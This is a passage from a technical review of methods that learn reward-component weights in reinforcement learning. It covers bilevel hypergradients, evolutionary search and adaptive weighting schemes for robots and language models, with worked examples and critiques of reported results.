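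where $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$. The expression raises the probability of high-scoring trajectories by changing the weights that produced the policy. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that common methods for learning a reward from human comparisons omit this term, because they treat the compared behavior as fixed data. On simulated robot tasks, their corrected method reduced the number of samples needed by up to 63%.

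### Learned shaping weights

Hu and colleagues call their method BiPaRS, for bilevel optimization of parameterized reward shaping. It trains the policy on the true reward plus a weighted shaping reward, $r+z_\phi f$, where $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the weighting network. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the policy with the modified reward and update it.
2. Run the updated policy on the original task and record the true rewards.
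3. Change the weights in the direction that would have increased those true rewards.

For the last step, they proved that the gradient is

$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\big],$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total true reward that the policy can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards counting for less. This looks like the ordinary policy gradient, but the derivative is with respect to the weights, which do not appear in the policy's formula. Hu and colleagues tried three ways of approximating it. "Explicit mapping" feeds the weights to the policy as an extra input, so software can differentiate the policy with respect to them. "Meta-gradient learning" differentiates through the latest policy update, as in the two-action example. "Incremental meta-gradient learning" also carries forward the effects of earlier updates, like the forward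 mode described above, and needs second derivatives unless the developer drops that term.

They tested these methods on the pole-balancing task with PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm. Each attempt lasted at most 200 steps, and the weights started at 1. With the helpful shaping reward and a choice of discrete pushes, PPO alone leveled off at 170 steps, while all the shaping methods came close to 200. In the version with continuous pushes, the average weight rose to 1.5 with the one-step method and 1.8 with the incremental one. Adding the shaping reward at a fixed weight of 1 also worked well, so there was little reason to learn the weight when the shaping reward was helpful.

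The methods mattered more when Hu and colleagues reversed the shaping reward, so that it penalized pushes that brought the pole upright. With a fixed weight of 1, the agent performed poorly throughout training. In the continuous version, both meta-gradient methods kept the pole up for about 180 steps, and explicit mapping kept it up for 130. The weights became negative, which turned the penalty for good pushes into a bonus. When a new agent started with these weights, it learned faster than before and ended up performing better than PPO without shaping.

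A single weight for all situations learned faster and did better than the weighting networks in both tests, because the shaping reward was either helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere. Hu and colleagues then made the reward helpful when the pole leaned right and harmful when it leaned left. The networks did best in this test because no single weight could suit both cases. Both results fit the earlier advice to start with global weights.

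### Behavior alignment reward functions

The method of Gupta and colleagues, called BARFI, gives the outer optimization more freedom. Its combined reward is

$$r_\phi=\phi_2\,r_p+\phi_3\,r_{\text{aux}}+\phi_1,$$

where $r_p$ is the primary reward and $r_{\text{aux}}$ is the designer's auxiliary reward. The weights $\phi_2$ and $\phi_3$ can vary by state, and $\phi_1$ is an extra reward that the algorithm invents. The outer objective is

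$$\max_{\phi,\gamma}\;J_p\big(\theta(\phi,\gamma)\big)-\lambda\gamma.$$

$J_p$ is the total primary reward that the trained policy earns. It does not include the auxiliary reward, so making the auxiliary reward easier to collect does not in itself increase $J_p$.

The second term is a regularizer on the discount factor $\gamma$, which determines how much later rewards count when training the policy. At 0.99, a reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its value, and at 0.5 it keeps 0.1%. The penalty favors reward functions that lead to good behavior even when $\gamma$ is low, which is possible only if they give useful feedback almost immediately. Without it, many reward functions could be equally good by the outer objective, including ones that never use the auxiliary reward, so that the agent learns slowly from the primary reward alone.

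BARFI computes the hypergradient from the end point of training, using the implicit formula $-v^{\top}H^{-1}g$. In reinforcement learning, each part is an average over trajectories. For a single weight on the auxiliary reward,

$$g=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\sum_{j\ge t}\gamma^{\,j-t}\,r_{\text{aux}}(s_j,a_j)\Big].$$

The vector $g$ is the policy gradient for the auxiliary reward alone. The matrix $H$ has the same form, but uses the combined reward and second derivatives of the log-probabilities. The vector $v$ is the policy gradient for the primary reward. Gupta and colleagues estimate $g$ and $H$ from stored trajectories, but collect new ones for $v$ because it measures how the current policy performs. They approximate the inverse of $H$ with a short Neumann series and start each round of training from the previous policy.

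#### When the outer objective is flat

A small change in a reward often leaves the best policy unchanged, which makes the hypergradient zero. In the two-action example, the best policy always chooses A if $z$ is below 1 and B if $z$ is above 1. The true reward is therefore 1 on one side of $z = 1$ and 0 on the other, and its slope is zero on both sides.

Gupta and colleagues deal with this by penalizing large policy parameters or by rewarding entropy, which is high when the policy spreads its choices. With an entropy bonus of strength $\kappa$, the best policy in the example chooses A with probability

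$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-z)/\kappa}}.$$

At $z=0.5$ and $\kappa=0.5$, the policy chooses A, the right option, 73% of the time, and the true reward changes with the weight at a rate of −0.39, so the hypergradient can now lower the weight. If $\kappa$ is 0.1 instead, the policy chooses A 99% of the time, but the rate is only −0.07. A developer therefore has to accept some randomness in the policy to get a usable gradient.

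#### Results with helpful and misleading rewards

For their own pole-balancing experiment, Gupta and colleagues built a simple controller that solves the task. The helpful auxiliary reward was 5 when the agent's action matched the controller's and −1 otherwise. The misleading one had the signs reversed. In another task, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the primary reward is 1 for reaching the top. The helpful auxiliary reward favored pushing in the direction of motion, and a less suitable one favored high speed. The table shows the average primary reward, which has a maximum of 500 for the pole and 1 for the car.

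| Task and auxiliary reward | BARFI | Simple sum | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, helpful | 487.2 | 498.9 | 9.0 |
| Pole, misleading | 475.5 | 9.0 | 500.0 |
| Car, helpful | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Car, partly helpful | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

Potential-based shaping is a standard formula that rewards changes in a hint's value from one step to the next. It provably preserves the best policy when the hint depends only on the state, but most of these hints also depended on the action. On the pole task, potential-based shaping failed with the good hint but succeeded with the bad one. BARFI did slightly worse than the simple sum when the hint was good and far better when it was bad.

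In a grid task, the agent earned 100 for reaching the goal and a misleading reward of 50 each time it entered the center square. When the two rewards were simply added, it learned to circle the center and never reach the goal. Here too, BARFI learned a negative weight for the misleading reward, which made entering the center a penalty. If a developer allowed only non-negative weights, the same gradient would probably push the weight down to zero and hold it there.

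The experiment closest to learning one global weight used a simulated two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. The primary reward was for moving forward, and the auxiliary reward penalized the effort its joints used. Simply adding the two rewards together worked at the usual penalty. When Gupta and colleagues made the penalty four times larger, only the two versions of BARFI still learned to run, one using the implicit formula and the other differentiating through every training step.

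These problems were small but still took a lot of computing. The runner's policy had a single hidden layer of 32 units, yet the runner experiments alone would have taken five to six years on one processor thread. All the experiments together would have taken 15 to 16 years.

### What the primary reward has to provide

The misleading rewards in these experiments lost their influence because following them did not improve the primary reward. That reward was reliable because a simulator can determine with certainty whether the pole has fallen or the car has reached the top. If the primary reward had been wrong, the same gradient would still have favored whichever auxiliary rewards increased it.

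The primary reward also has to include everything the developer values. Hu and colleagues tested their method on five simulated robots with a shaping reward for keeping the average force on the joints below 0.25. They took this shaping reward from earlier work that had used it as a safety constraint, but they cared only about the primary reward. On the one-legged Hopper, the meta-gradient methods first reduced the force and then increased it, and they earned far more primary reward than the baselines. This is a good result if force doesn't matter, but for someone who needed the robot to move gently, the method would have removed a safeguard because the primary reward didn't account for force.

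Finally, the agent must sometimes succeed. If it reaches the goal in 1% of attempts and the algorithm collects three trajectories per weight update, as BARFI did, 97% of the updates will include no successful trajectory. When the primary reward is 0 for every failure, those updates contain no information about which weights would help. Gupta and colleagues begin with a warm-up period in which the agent collects data using the simple sum of the rewards. This can help if the auxiliary reward leads the agent near the goal, but a misleading one may keep it away.

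For the coding assistant, passing a good set of tests comes fairly close to a trusted primary reward for correctness. Clarity has no comparable reward, because another language model scores it. The robot experiments therefore support using a hypergradient to find out whether training for brevity or clarity helps correctness, but they do not show how to balance correctness, brevity and clarity when the company wants each for its own sake.

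### How many samples the theory requires

*On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gave the first bound on the number of samples needed when states and actions can vary continuously. The paper measures error by the squared length of the outer gradient, which is zero when no small change in the weights would help. Reducing this error to $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-3}$ samples, ignoring logarithms, so a tenfold smaller error takes about a thousand times as many. An earlier result, limited to small problems that fit in a table, required $\epsilon^{-3.5}$.

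Their algorithm avoids second derivatives by training two policies. One maximizes the weighted sum. The other maximizes the weighted sum plus a small multiple $\sigma$ of the validation score. When the weights affect only the weighted sum, the gradient simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial w_k}\approx\frac{J_k(\theta_\sigma)-J_k(\theta^{*})}{\sigma},$$

where $\theta_\sigma$ is the second policy and $\theta^{*}$ is the first. A component deserves more weight if the policy that also pursues the validation score collects more of it. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.1, and average correctness is 0.62 for the second policy and 0.60 for the first. The derivative for correctness is then 0.2.

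The formula agrees with the implicit formula in the earlier example, where the policy has one parameter and the weighted sum is $w\theta-\theta^2$. If the validation score is $\theta$, the two best parameters are $w/2$ and $(w+\sigma)/2$, and the derivative is 0.5 with both formulas. But when the rewards are sampled, dividing by $\sigma$ magnifies the noise. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the difference between the two averages becomes an error of 0.1 in the derivative. A larger $\sigma$ reduces this noise but makes the formula less accurate, and the number of samples in the bound reflects this tradeoff.

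More recently, in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) reduced the number of samples needed for an error of $\epsilon$ to about $\epsilon^{-2}$, so a tenfold smaller error takes about a hundred times as many samples. They use an entropy bonus, which makes the best policy an explicit function of the rewards, as in the two-action example. This lets them compute a hypergradient without second derivatives.

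These results depend on conditions that a large network may not meet. Gaur and colleagues assume that the gradient is large whenever the policy is far from the best one, so training cannot get stuck at a poor policy. Saxena and colleagues drop this kind of assumption for the outer objective. Gaur and colleagues' bound also includes an error that more samples cannot remove, because practical algorithms estimate future rewards with a neural network that may be inaccurate. Since the constants are unknown, a developer cannot use either result to calculate how many trajectories to collect.

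*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) scores the policy that a fixed training algorithm returns, even if that policy is not the best one or there are several best ones. The method gets a gradient by adding randomness to the training rewards without changing their averages. For example, a reward of 0.7 could become a random reward that is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The weights then affect training only through known probabilities, so the log-probability method works for the whole training run and doesn't require differentiating through the updates. The gradient estimate is correct on average, but it would probably be very noisy for a long run with many random rewards.

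### Searching without a gradient

A developer can also treat the whole training run as a black box that takes weights and returns a score. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robots that have to cope with unfamiliar physics. Its method, GERS, trains the robot in one environment with normal physics and adds a weighted sum of the robot's state and action readings to its reward. GERS searches for weights that maximize the average original reward in 25 validation environments, where mass and either friction or gravity range from a tenth to three times their usual values.

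The search uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws candidate weights from a bell-shaped distribution. In each of 100 generations, it draws 60 candidates, trains a policy with each for 81,920 steps, and ranks the policies by validation score. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution toward the better candidates. The next generation starts from the best policy of the current one. Usaratniwart and colleagues chose this approach partly because they assume that the developer can't see what happens in the validation environments. For example, a client might run a security agent on a private network and report only its final score. Without the trajectories, the developer has no log-probabilities to differentiate.

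The table shows average scores in 100 new environments. Domain randomization trains directly on the 25 validation environments as well as the normal one, so it needs access that GERS does not have.

| Robot | PPO, normal physics only | GERS | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 927 | 907 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,674 | 1,260 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 3,992 | 4,956 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,566 | 2,741 |

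None of the gains over PPO was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With five runs per method, the lowest possible p-value was 0.0079, so no gain could have met the corrected threshold of 0.00625. The pendulum and Hopper both reached that lowest value because every GERS run beat every PPO run. The gains there are probably real, but their cause is less certain. GERS trains thousands of policies and repeatedly keeps the best one, which could raise the score even if the learned weights had no effect. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this by running the same selection process with the original reward.

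The search also takes far more training than PPO alone, about 490 million steps for a full search compared with 30 million. It still did not settle on final weights, because each candidate trained too briefly for its score to be a good measure of its weights, and the resulting ranking errors kept the distribution from narrowing.

*Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids such short trials by training every candidate from scratch. It searches for a schedule that changes three weights during training. Each weight has five control points, so the search must choose 15 numbers. Each candidate's score is its task reward over 50 episodes after training ends, so the score reflects the whole run and avoids the bias of a short look-ahead. The search uses the same random seeds for every candidate, which makes comparisons fairer but may favor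 schedules that suit those seeds.

Bayesian optimization may need fewer runs, which matters when each one takes a lot of compute. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses that model to choose the next weights to try. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) uses a language model to write the reward components and Bayesian optimization to set their weights, and Bayesian optimization found much better weights than the language model did.

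*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested whether changing only the weights could fix a poor reward function in a racing game. It took reward functions from two unsuccessful attempts and adjusted their weights so that their rewards tracked those of the best reward function as closely as possible. After retraining, the new weights improved the results in one case but were not enough in the other.

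### A second agent that sets the weights

*A Multi-Agent system for Multi-Objective constrained optimization* (Filippini, 2026) uses a separate reinforcement learning agent to choose the weights. In the test, a task agent decides how many copies of a program to run on a small server. Running more copies costs more, but running too few causes the server to reject requests. The task agent's reward puts a weight of $w$ on avoiding rejections and $1-w$ on saving money.

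The second agent picks $w$ and holds it fixed for 15,000 training iterations. It then receives only the average cost and rejection rate. The agent gets no reward if the rejection rate is above 5%, and otherwise its reward is meant to favor low cost. Starting from 0.99, the weight settled between 0.8 and 0.9, and the rejection rate approached 5%.

The outer score here sets a limit on one objective and a preference on the other, which may be easier for people to state than an exchange rate. The coding company could ask for the shortest answers that still solve 80% of the validation problems. But the experiment had only one weight with about a hundred possible values, which a simple search could have handled. Filippini has not yet compared the method with Bayesian optimization or other ways of choosing weights. A second agent seems most useful when conditions keep changing, because it can learn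 which weights suit which conditions, whereas a search would have to start again.

### When to search instead

A gradient-free search is the better choice when there are only a few weights and the developer can complete many training runs, especially if the runs can happen in parallel. It is also better when a weight's effects appear late in training, since a search can score finished policies. It can also cross flat regions of the outer objective by comparing weight settings that are far apart. If the validation trajectories are hidden, as in the security example, a search may be the only practical option.

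If people rate the answers, the company still has the answers and their log-probabilities, and a policy gradient can use a human rating as easily as any other number. Human ratings alone are therefore not a reason to search. The difficulty is that every weight update needs new ratings.

A hypergradient makes more sense than a search when the weights vary by situation, because searching over thousands of numbers would take far too many runs. A developer might also consider one for a few global weights if a training run takes too many resources to repeat. That is rarely true for a small robot in a simulator, so a search over two or three weights should come first.

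## Applying the method to language models

The case for learning weights within a single run is strongest for language models, because each run takes so much compute. One run with an eight-billion-parameter model took Lu and colleagues about 14 hours on eight large GPUs, so a search over 25 sets of weights would have taken about two weeks on the same machine. Yet papers that adjust reward weights for language models rarely compute a full hypergradient, and most don't use held-out data to set the weights.

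### Why full hypergradients are rare

Memory is one obstacle, since storing just 100 training steps of an eight-billion-parameter model for a backward pass would take nearly 10 terabytes. Forward-mode differentiation avoids this storage, but with three objective weights it needs three Hessian products at every step. Even first derivatives are awkward at this scale because, as He and colleagues point out, collecting a separate gradient for each reward component takes custom code when several GPUs share the training.

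A language model in reinforcement learning trains on its own sampled answers, so an early change in the reward weights alters the later training data. An exact hypergradient has to account for this with log-probability terms for every earlier batch, and over hundreds of steps the noise in those terms would probably overwhelm the signal.

Sometimes the developer also can't see inside the training process, for example because an outside service does the fine-tuning. Neither second derivatives nor stored training steps are then available. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* addresses this case.

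Researchers therefore use substitutes that need less computation. Some estimate the effect of the weights over a single training step, which takes only first derivatives, and others compare two trained copies of the model. The methods that need the least computation use no derivatives and set the weights from statistics of the rewards.

### Dynamic reward weighting

Lu and colleagues derive their gradient method from a bilevel problem in which the outer score is the plain sum of the components, with each counting equally. Let $g_k$ be the training gradient of component $k$ and $\eta$ the step size, as before. To a first approximation, one training step raises the plain sum by

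$$\eta\sum_k w_k I_k,\qquad\text{where}\quad I_k=g_k\cdot\sum_j g_j.$$

The quantity $I_k$ is the influence of component $k$. Apart from the step size, it is the one-step hypergradient with the sum of the training gradients in place of the validation gradient. It equals the squared length of the component's own gradient plus that gradient's inner products with the other components' gradients. A component therefore has high influence if the policy can still improve on it quickly, or if improving it also improves the others.

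Because this estimate is linear in the weights, maximizing it directly would put all the weight on the component with the most influence. Lu and colleagues prevent this with a penalty of strength $\mu$ on the distance from the previous weights, measured by relative entropy. The best weights are then

$$w_k\leftarrow\frac{w_k\,e^{\eta I_k/\mu}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{\eta I_j/\mu}},$$

which is the multiplicative update from earlier with a different signal in the exponent.

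Suppose again that the training gradients are (2, 0) for correctness and (0, 1) for brevity. Their sum is (2, 1), so the influences are 4 and 1. If $\eta/\mu$ is 0.1, equal weights become about 0.57 and 0.43. Now suppose the company's validation score depends only on brevity, with a gradient of (0, 1). A true one-step hypergradient would be zero for correctness and positive for brevity, but this rule would still move weight to correctness because it uses only gradients from the training batch.

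The rule is even more sensitive to scale than the one-step hypergradient. Multiplying the correctness reward by ten raises its influence from 4 to 400, because its gradient appears on both sides of the inner product. Noise also lengthens gradients, so the policy can appear to have more to learn from a badly measured component.

The outer score is a fixed sum of the same components, so learned weights can beat equal weights only by changing how training proceeds, for example by making learning faster or producing a better policy when training stops early.

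Lu and colleagues proved that the ratio between any two weights stays bounded if the sum of $\eta/\mu$ over all updates is finite. They therefore used a learning rate that shrinks during training. This keeps any weight from collapsing to zero, but the weights can then settle simply because the updates have become small.

#### Removing two limits on the policy

Training algorithms for language models usually limit how far the policy can move. A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy's word probabilities drift from those of a reference model, usually the one training started from. Clipping removes the incentive to change a word's probability by more than about 20% in one round of updates. Both limits interfere with the assumption that the total gradient is the weighted sum of the components' gradients.

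For their gradient method, Lu and colleagues left the KL penalty out of the reward and raised the clipping limit from 0.2 to 100, which effectively disables clipping. Their settings still list a KL coefficient of 0.001, so a small penalty may have remained elsewhere in the loss. They found that results improved without clipping, but a developer who copies these settings gives up two safeguards that help when the policy exploits a flaw in one of its rewards.

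To save computation, they calculated the influences from only the middle layers of the network. A run still took about 24 hours, compared with 14 hours for their other method.

#### How the weights moved

The main experiments trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on Math500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Each of the three rewards was 0 or 1. Accuracy required an exact match with the right answer, conciseness depended on how the response's length compared with the average length of earlier responses, and clarity required explicit steps marked by words such as "first" and "second".

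The weights on conciseness, accuracy and clarity each started at about a third. Early on, weight shifted from conciseness to accuracy. The weight on conciseness then stayed at about 0.2 while the weight on accuracy kept rising, so any later increase must have come from the weight on clarity.

Lu and colleagues explain this pattern partly by how quickly the model learned each objective. A model trained only for conciseness gave its shortest answers at about step 165, while one trained only for clarity reached its best score after step 240. Accuracy and clarity also seemed to reinforce each other and to do little for conciseness. The model trained only for accuracy and the one trained only for clarity kept similar word probabilities, while those of the model trained only for conciseness moved steadily away from both.

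#### Results against fixed weights

The table compares the learned weights with three sets of fixed weights, using GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO. RLOO is a variant of REINFORCE that compares each response with the average of the others. Each cell gives accuracy, length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the checkpoints on a run's Pareto front.

| Algorithm | Fixed, more weight on accuracy | Fixed, equal | Fixed, less weight on accuracy | Learned |
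|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6% / 831 / 0.948 | 83.0% / 861 / 0.960 | 83.5% / 842 / 0.950 | 83.6% / 650 / 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | 76.4% / 1,375 / 0.830 | 76.0% / 1,336 / 0.850 | 75.5% / 1,361 / 0.825 | 80.2% / 1,202 / 0.868 |
| RLOO | 81.5% / 1,100 / 0.905 | 82.0% / 847 / 0.937 | 83.0% / 824 / 0.940 | 82.0% / 701 / 0.980 |

With GRPO, the learned weights matched the best fixed weights on accuracy and shortened the answers by over a fifth. With REINFORCE, they beat the best fixed weights on every objective. With RLOO, they gave the shortest and clearest answers but were a point less accurate than the best fixed weights.

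However, the fixed weights in this table may have done unusually badly. Lu and colleagues also trained models with the same fixed weights using a constant learning rate and ordinary clipping, as baselines for their other method. In those runs, GRPO with less weight on accuracy reached 83.7% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970, almost the same as with the learned weights. RLOO reached 83.0% and 565 tokens, better than the learned weights on both accuracy and length. The learned weights kept a clear lead in accuracy only with REINFORCE, where their answers were much longer. The learning rate and clipping may therefore explain much of the apparent benefit of learning the weights.

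Lu and colleagues ran further tests on algebra problems and secure database queries, and with other models, using the same constant learning rate for every method. The gradient method still gave the best trade-offs overall, but it helped less with two other models, whose accuracy fell whenever their answers became shorter.

#### The version with a validation set

The other method in the paper does use held-out data. After every training step, it measures the policy's average scores on a validation set and checks whether they extend the Pareto front found so far. The gain is the increase in hypervolume, the volume of the region of scores that the front dominates. With two objectives, a front containing only the point (0.6, 0.5) covers an area of 0.30. Adding the point (0.5, 0.7) increases the area by 0.10.

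The algorithm then multiplies all the rewards in the next step by

$$0.5+1.5\tanh(\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gain in hypervolume. The factor is 0.5 if there is no gain and about 0.65 for a gain of 0.10. Because every component gets the same factor, the ratios between the objective weights stay as the developer set them. The validation set affects how strongly the policy learns from a step, but not how it trades correctness against brevity.

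With REINFORCE, this method improved all three objectives for two of the three sets of weights. For equal weights, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 78.8%. With standard GRPO, the common factor should have almost no effect, because dividing by the spread of the rewards cancels it. Accuracy still changed by −0.7 to +1.8 points in the GRPO runs. If the factor did cancel, these changes show how much two equivalent runs can differ, and they are as large as many of the gains that papers in this area report.

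### Comparing an objective with its own recent past

Wang, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *FedMOA*, adjust weights during federated learning, in which several clients train copies of a model on private data and a server combines the copies. Each client rewards correct answers along with one or two other qualities, such as the right layout. For each component, the method compares the gradient at the current step with the gradient at the previous one:

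$$w_k\leftarrow w_k+\lambda\,g_k^{(t)}\cdot g_k^{(t-1)}.$$

The method uses a rate $\lambda$ of 0.01 and, as a last step, adjusts the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. To limit computation, it takes gradients with respect to one hidden layer instead of all the parameters.

The rule adapts an older method for tuning learning rates. If two successive gradients point the same way, the last step could have been longer. For a reward component, this suggests that it is improving steadily and would improve faster with more weight. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the component may be close to its peak. Suppose the correctness gradient goes from (2, 0) to (1, 0) and the brevity gradient goes from (0, 1) to (0, −0.5). The inner products are 2 and −0.5, so the weights change from 0.5 each to about 0.51 for correctness and 0.49 for brevity.

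In effect, each component serves as its own validation score. The inner product estimates whether more weight on correctness would have improved correctness, but does not measure any effect on brevity or clarity. The method uses no held-out data to set the weights, although Wang and colleagues used validation results to choose the final checkpoint.

The experiments trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the hardest test used 15 clients with different data and rewards. In that test, the method scored 64.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 62.6% for ordinary federated GRPO. Its score was 72.4% compared with 72.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 52.4% compared with 50.6% on the programming benchmark HumanEval, a difference of three problems out of 164.

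Only part of the improvement came from the weights. FedMOA also changes how the server combines the models, and this change alone raised accuracy on MATH to 64.0%. Adding adaptive weights contributed the remaining 0.8 points and raised the average combined reward from 0.776 to 0.827.

For a company training a single model, the individual clients' results are more relevant, because the weights change within each client. When all clients had the same kind of data and the same rewards, their average accuracy on GSM8K was 72.44% with FedMOA and 72.53% without it. On MATH, it was 64.55% with FedMOA and 64.78% without it. These figures give little reason to expect the rule to help outside federated learning.

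### Using the spread of rewards in a batch

SAW, the method of He and colleagues, needs no gradients for its weights. It computes each component's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of its rewards in the current training batch divided by their mean $\mu_k$, and gives each component its share of the total:

$$w_k=\frac{\sigma_k/\mu_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j/\mu_j}.$$

With GDPO, it applies the weights after normalizing each component. The batch statistics come from training prompts, so SAW uses no held-out data either.

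For a reward that is either 0 or 1, the coefficient depends only on the pass rate $p$ and equals $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. Rewards with pass rates of 90% and 10% have the same standard deviation, 0.3, but their coefficients are 0.33 and 3. If these were the only two components, the one with the 10% pass rate would get 90% of the weight. SAW therefore gives more weight to rare rewards as well as to variable ones.

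The formula requires a positive mean, so He and colleagues first subtract the lowest possible value from any reward that can be negative. The weights then depend on a minimum that may never occur in training. Suppose a correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. After the shift, its mean is 5 and its coefficient is 0.1. If the scale had started at −10, the same responses would give a coefficient of about 0.04. He and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that a learned reward model may have no known minimum.

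SAW doesn't measure how important each objective is, but a developer can multiply its weights by fixed priorities. The company could set priorities of 2 for correctness and 1 for brevity, and SAW would still adjust its own weights as training progressed.

He et al. compared SAW with the gradient method of Lu et al. on two tasks. In one, models learned to call software tools. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter model summarized Reddit posts, and another language model scored the summaries out of 20.

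| Task and algorithm | Equal weights | Gradient method | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, 1.5B model, GRPO | 32.55% | 33.41% | 33.53% |
| Tools, 1.5B model, GDPO | 33.82% | 33.93% | 34.02% |
| Tools, 3B model, GRPO | 36.27% | 35.60% | 36.35% |
| Tools, 3B model, GDPO | 35.58% | 36.43% | 36.62% |
| Summaries, GRPO | 18.20 | 18.76 | 18.80 |
| Summaries, GDPO | 18.80 | 18.94 | 19.07 |

SAW had the highest score in every row, but most of its leads are tiny. The tool benchmark has about 3,300 cases, so a score near 34% has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, although comparing models on the same cases is somewhat more precise. He et al. averaged four evaluations of each model, which does not remove the variation between training runs. The summary results are also weakened because the same language model supplied both the training rewards and the final scores.

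With two components, the gradient method made each training step 159% to 189% longer, while SAW added less than 3%. Since their results were so similar, SAW is the better of the two when computing time matters.

#### Which objective is easy

In the experiments of Lu and colleagues and in FedMOA, the model learned style and format quickly, and accuracy improved more slowly. But in the tool-calling run of He and colleagues, correctness leveled off first. A developer who assumed that format is always learned first would have lowered the wrong weight in that run.

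The order probably depends on the starting model and on how much partial credit each reward gives, so the company should measure it in a short run by recording the mean and spread of every component. A reward can stop varying long before the model is good at the task. In the tool-calling run, the correctness reward had almost no relative spread early in training, yet the finished models solved only about a third of the benchmark.

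### Giving more weight to criteria that the model fails

For open-ended questions, developers often score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. Rubrics can differ from prompt to prompt, so tuning every weight by hand is impractical. Several methods from 2026 instead raise the weight of criteria that the model being trained often fails.

*CompoWorld* (AllSpark Team, 2026) uses the simplest rule to train agents on tasks that involve several software services. The model attempts each task several times, and the weight of a criterion is a small constant plus the share of attempts that failed it. With a constant of 0.1, criteria with pass rates of 100%, 50% and 0% get weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 1.1. The model learns nothing from the most heavily weighted criterion, because every attempt scores zero on it. Only the criterion with a 50% pass rate distinguishes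 between the attempts. The trained agent scored an average of 9.17 points higher than its starting model across eight benchmarks, but this gain also reflects the new training tasks and example solutions.

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close each criterion is to its maximum, with the best answers in a group counting most. It then multiplies each criterion's starting weight by the square of the remaining room for improvement. A criterion at 90% of its maximum gets a factor of 0.01 and one at 50% gets 0.25, so equal starting weights become about 0.04 and 0.96 after rescaling. Across three models and six benchmarks, the better of the method's two versions always beat the best fixed weighting. The average gains were 1.38 to 2.50 points, larger and more consistent than SAW's.

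*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) changes the weights only between stages of training. It groups similar criteria and gives a group more weight if the model fails it more often than the average group. It also limits how far the weights can move and preserves their order of importance, so a nice-to-have criterion can never outweigh an otherwise similar essential one. This safeguard would be sensible for other methods too, because it keeps learned weights from reversing a priority that people set.

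None of these rules uses held-out data to set the weights. Fan and Yoon use their held-out cases only to approve changes to the wording of criteria. A high failure rate alone can't show whether a criterion is hard, unimportant or badly scored.

Fan and Yoon also tested whether the final rubric was useful on its own. Training a new model with it raised the score on HealthBench-Hard, a medical benchmark, from 8.83 to 9.04, compared with 10.56 for ordinary GRPO with the original rubric and 13.02 for the full method. Weights suited to the end of training may therefore be poor weights to start with. In Gama and Grassi's image experiments, by contrast, averaged weights worked well when held constant. However, Fan and Yoon trained each version only once, and the final rubric differed from the original in its wording as well as its weights.

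### Weighting training data with a validation set

In the work closest to learning reward weights from a validation set, researchers train a language model on several data sources and choose the weight on each source's loss to minimize the loss on held-out data.

Verma, Tec and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe a way to do this without second derivatives. It amounts to the two-policy method of Gaur and colleagues, with losses in place of rewards. One copy of the model, with parameters $\psi$, minimizes the weighted training loss. The other, with parameters $\theta$, minimizes the validation loss plus $\alpha$ times the weighted training loss. The derivative for the weight on source $i$ is then

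$$\alpha\,\big(L_i(\theta)-L_i(\psi)\big),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on that source and $\alpha$ takes the place of $1/\sigma$. A negative derivative means that more weight on the source should reduce the validation loss.

Verma and colleagues use this approach to train models for long conversations, from a mixture of real and artificial examples. A small network gives each conversation its own weight. Each round has four steps:

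1. Train the first copy on the weighted mixture.
2. Reset the second copy to match the first.
3. Train the second copy on the validation data and the weighted mixture together.
4. Hold both copies fixed and update the weighting network.

The weighting network learns up to ten times more slowly than the model. If the weights change before the model has adjusted to them, the losses partly reflect unfinished training, and the weights can become extreme. Verma and colleagues report consistent gains over equal weights and over reweighting only the real data. The network had not simply learned to prefer real data, since it raised the weights of artificial conversations that resembled real ones and lowered the weights of some poor real ones.

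They also derived a bound on how long the model takes to complete a task. The bound gets worse as the weights become more selective, because this lowers the effective number of conversations (one divided by the sum of the squared weights). With 1,000 conversations, putting equal weight on 100 and none on the rest reduces the effective number to 100.

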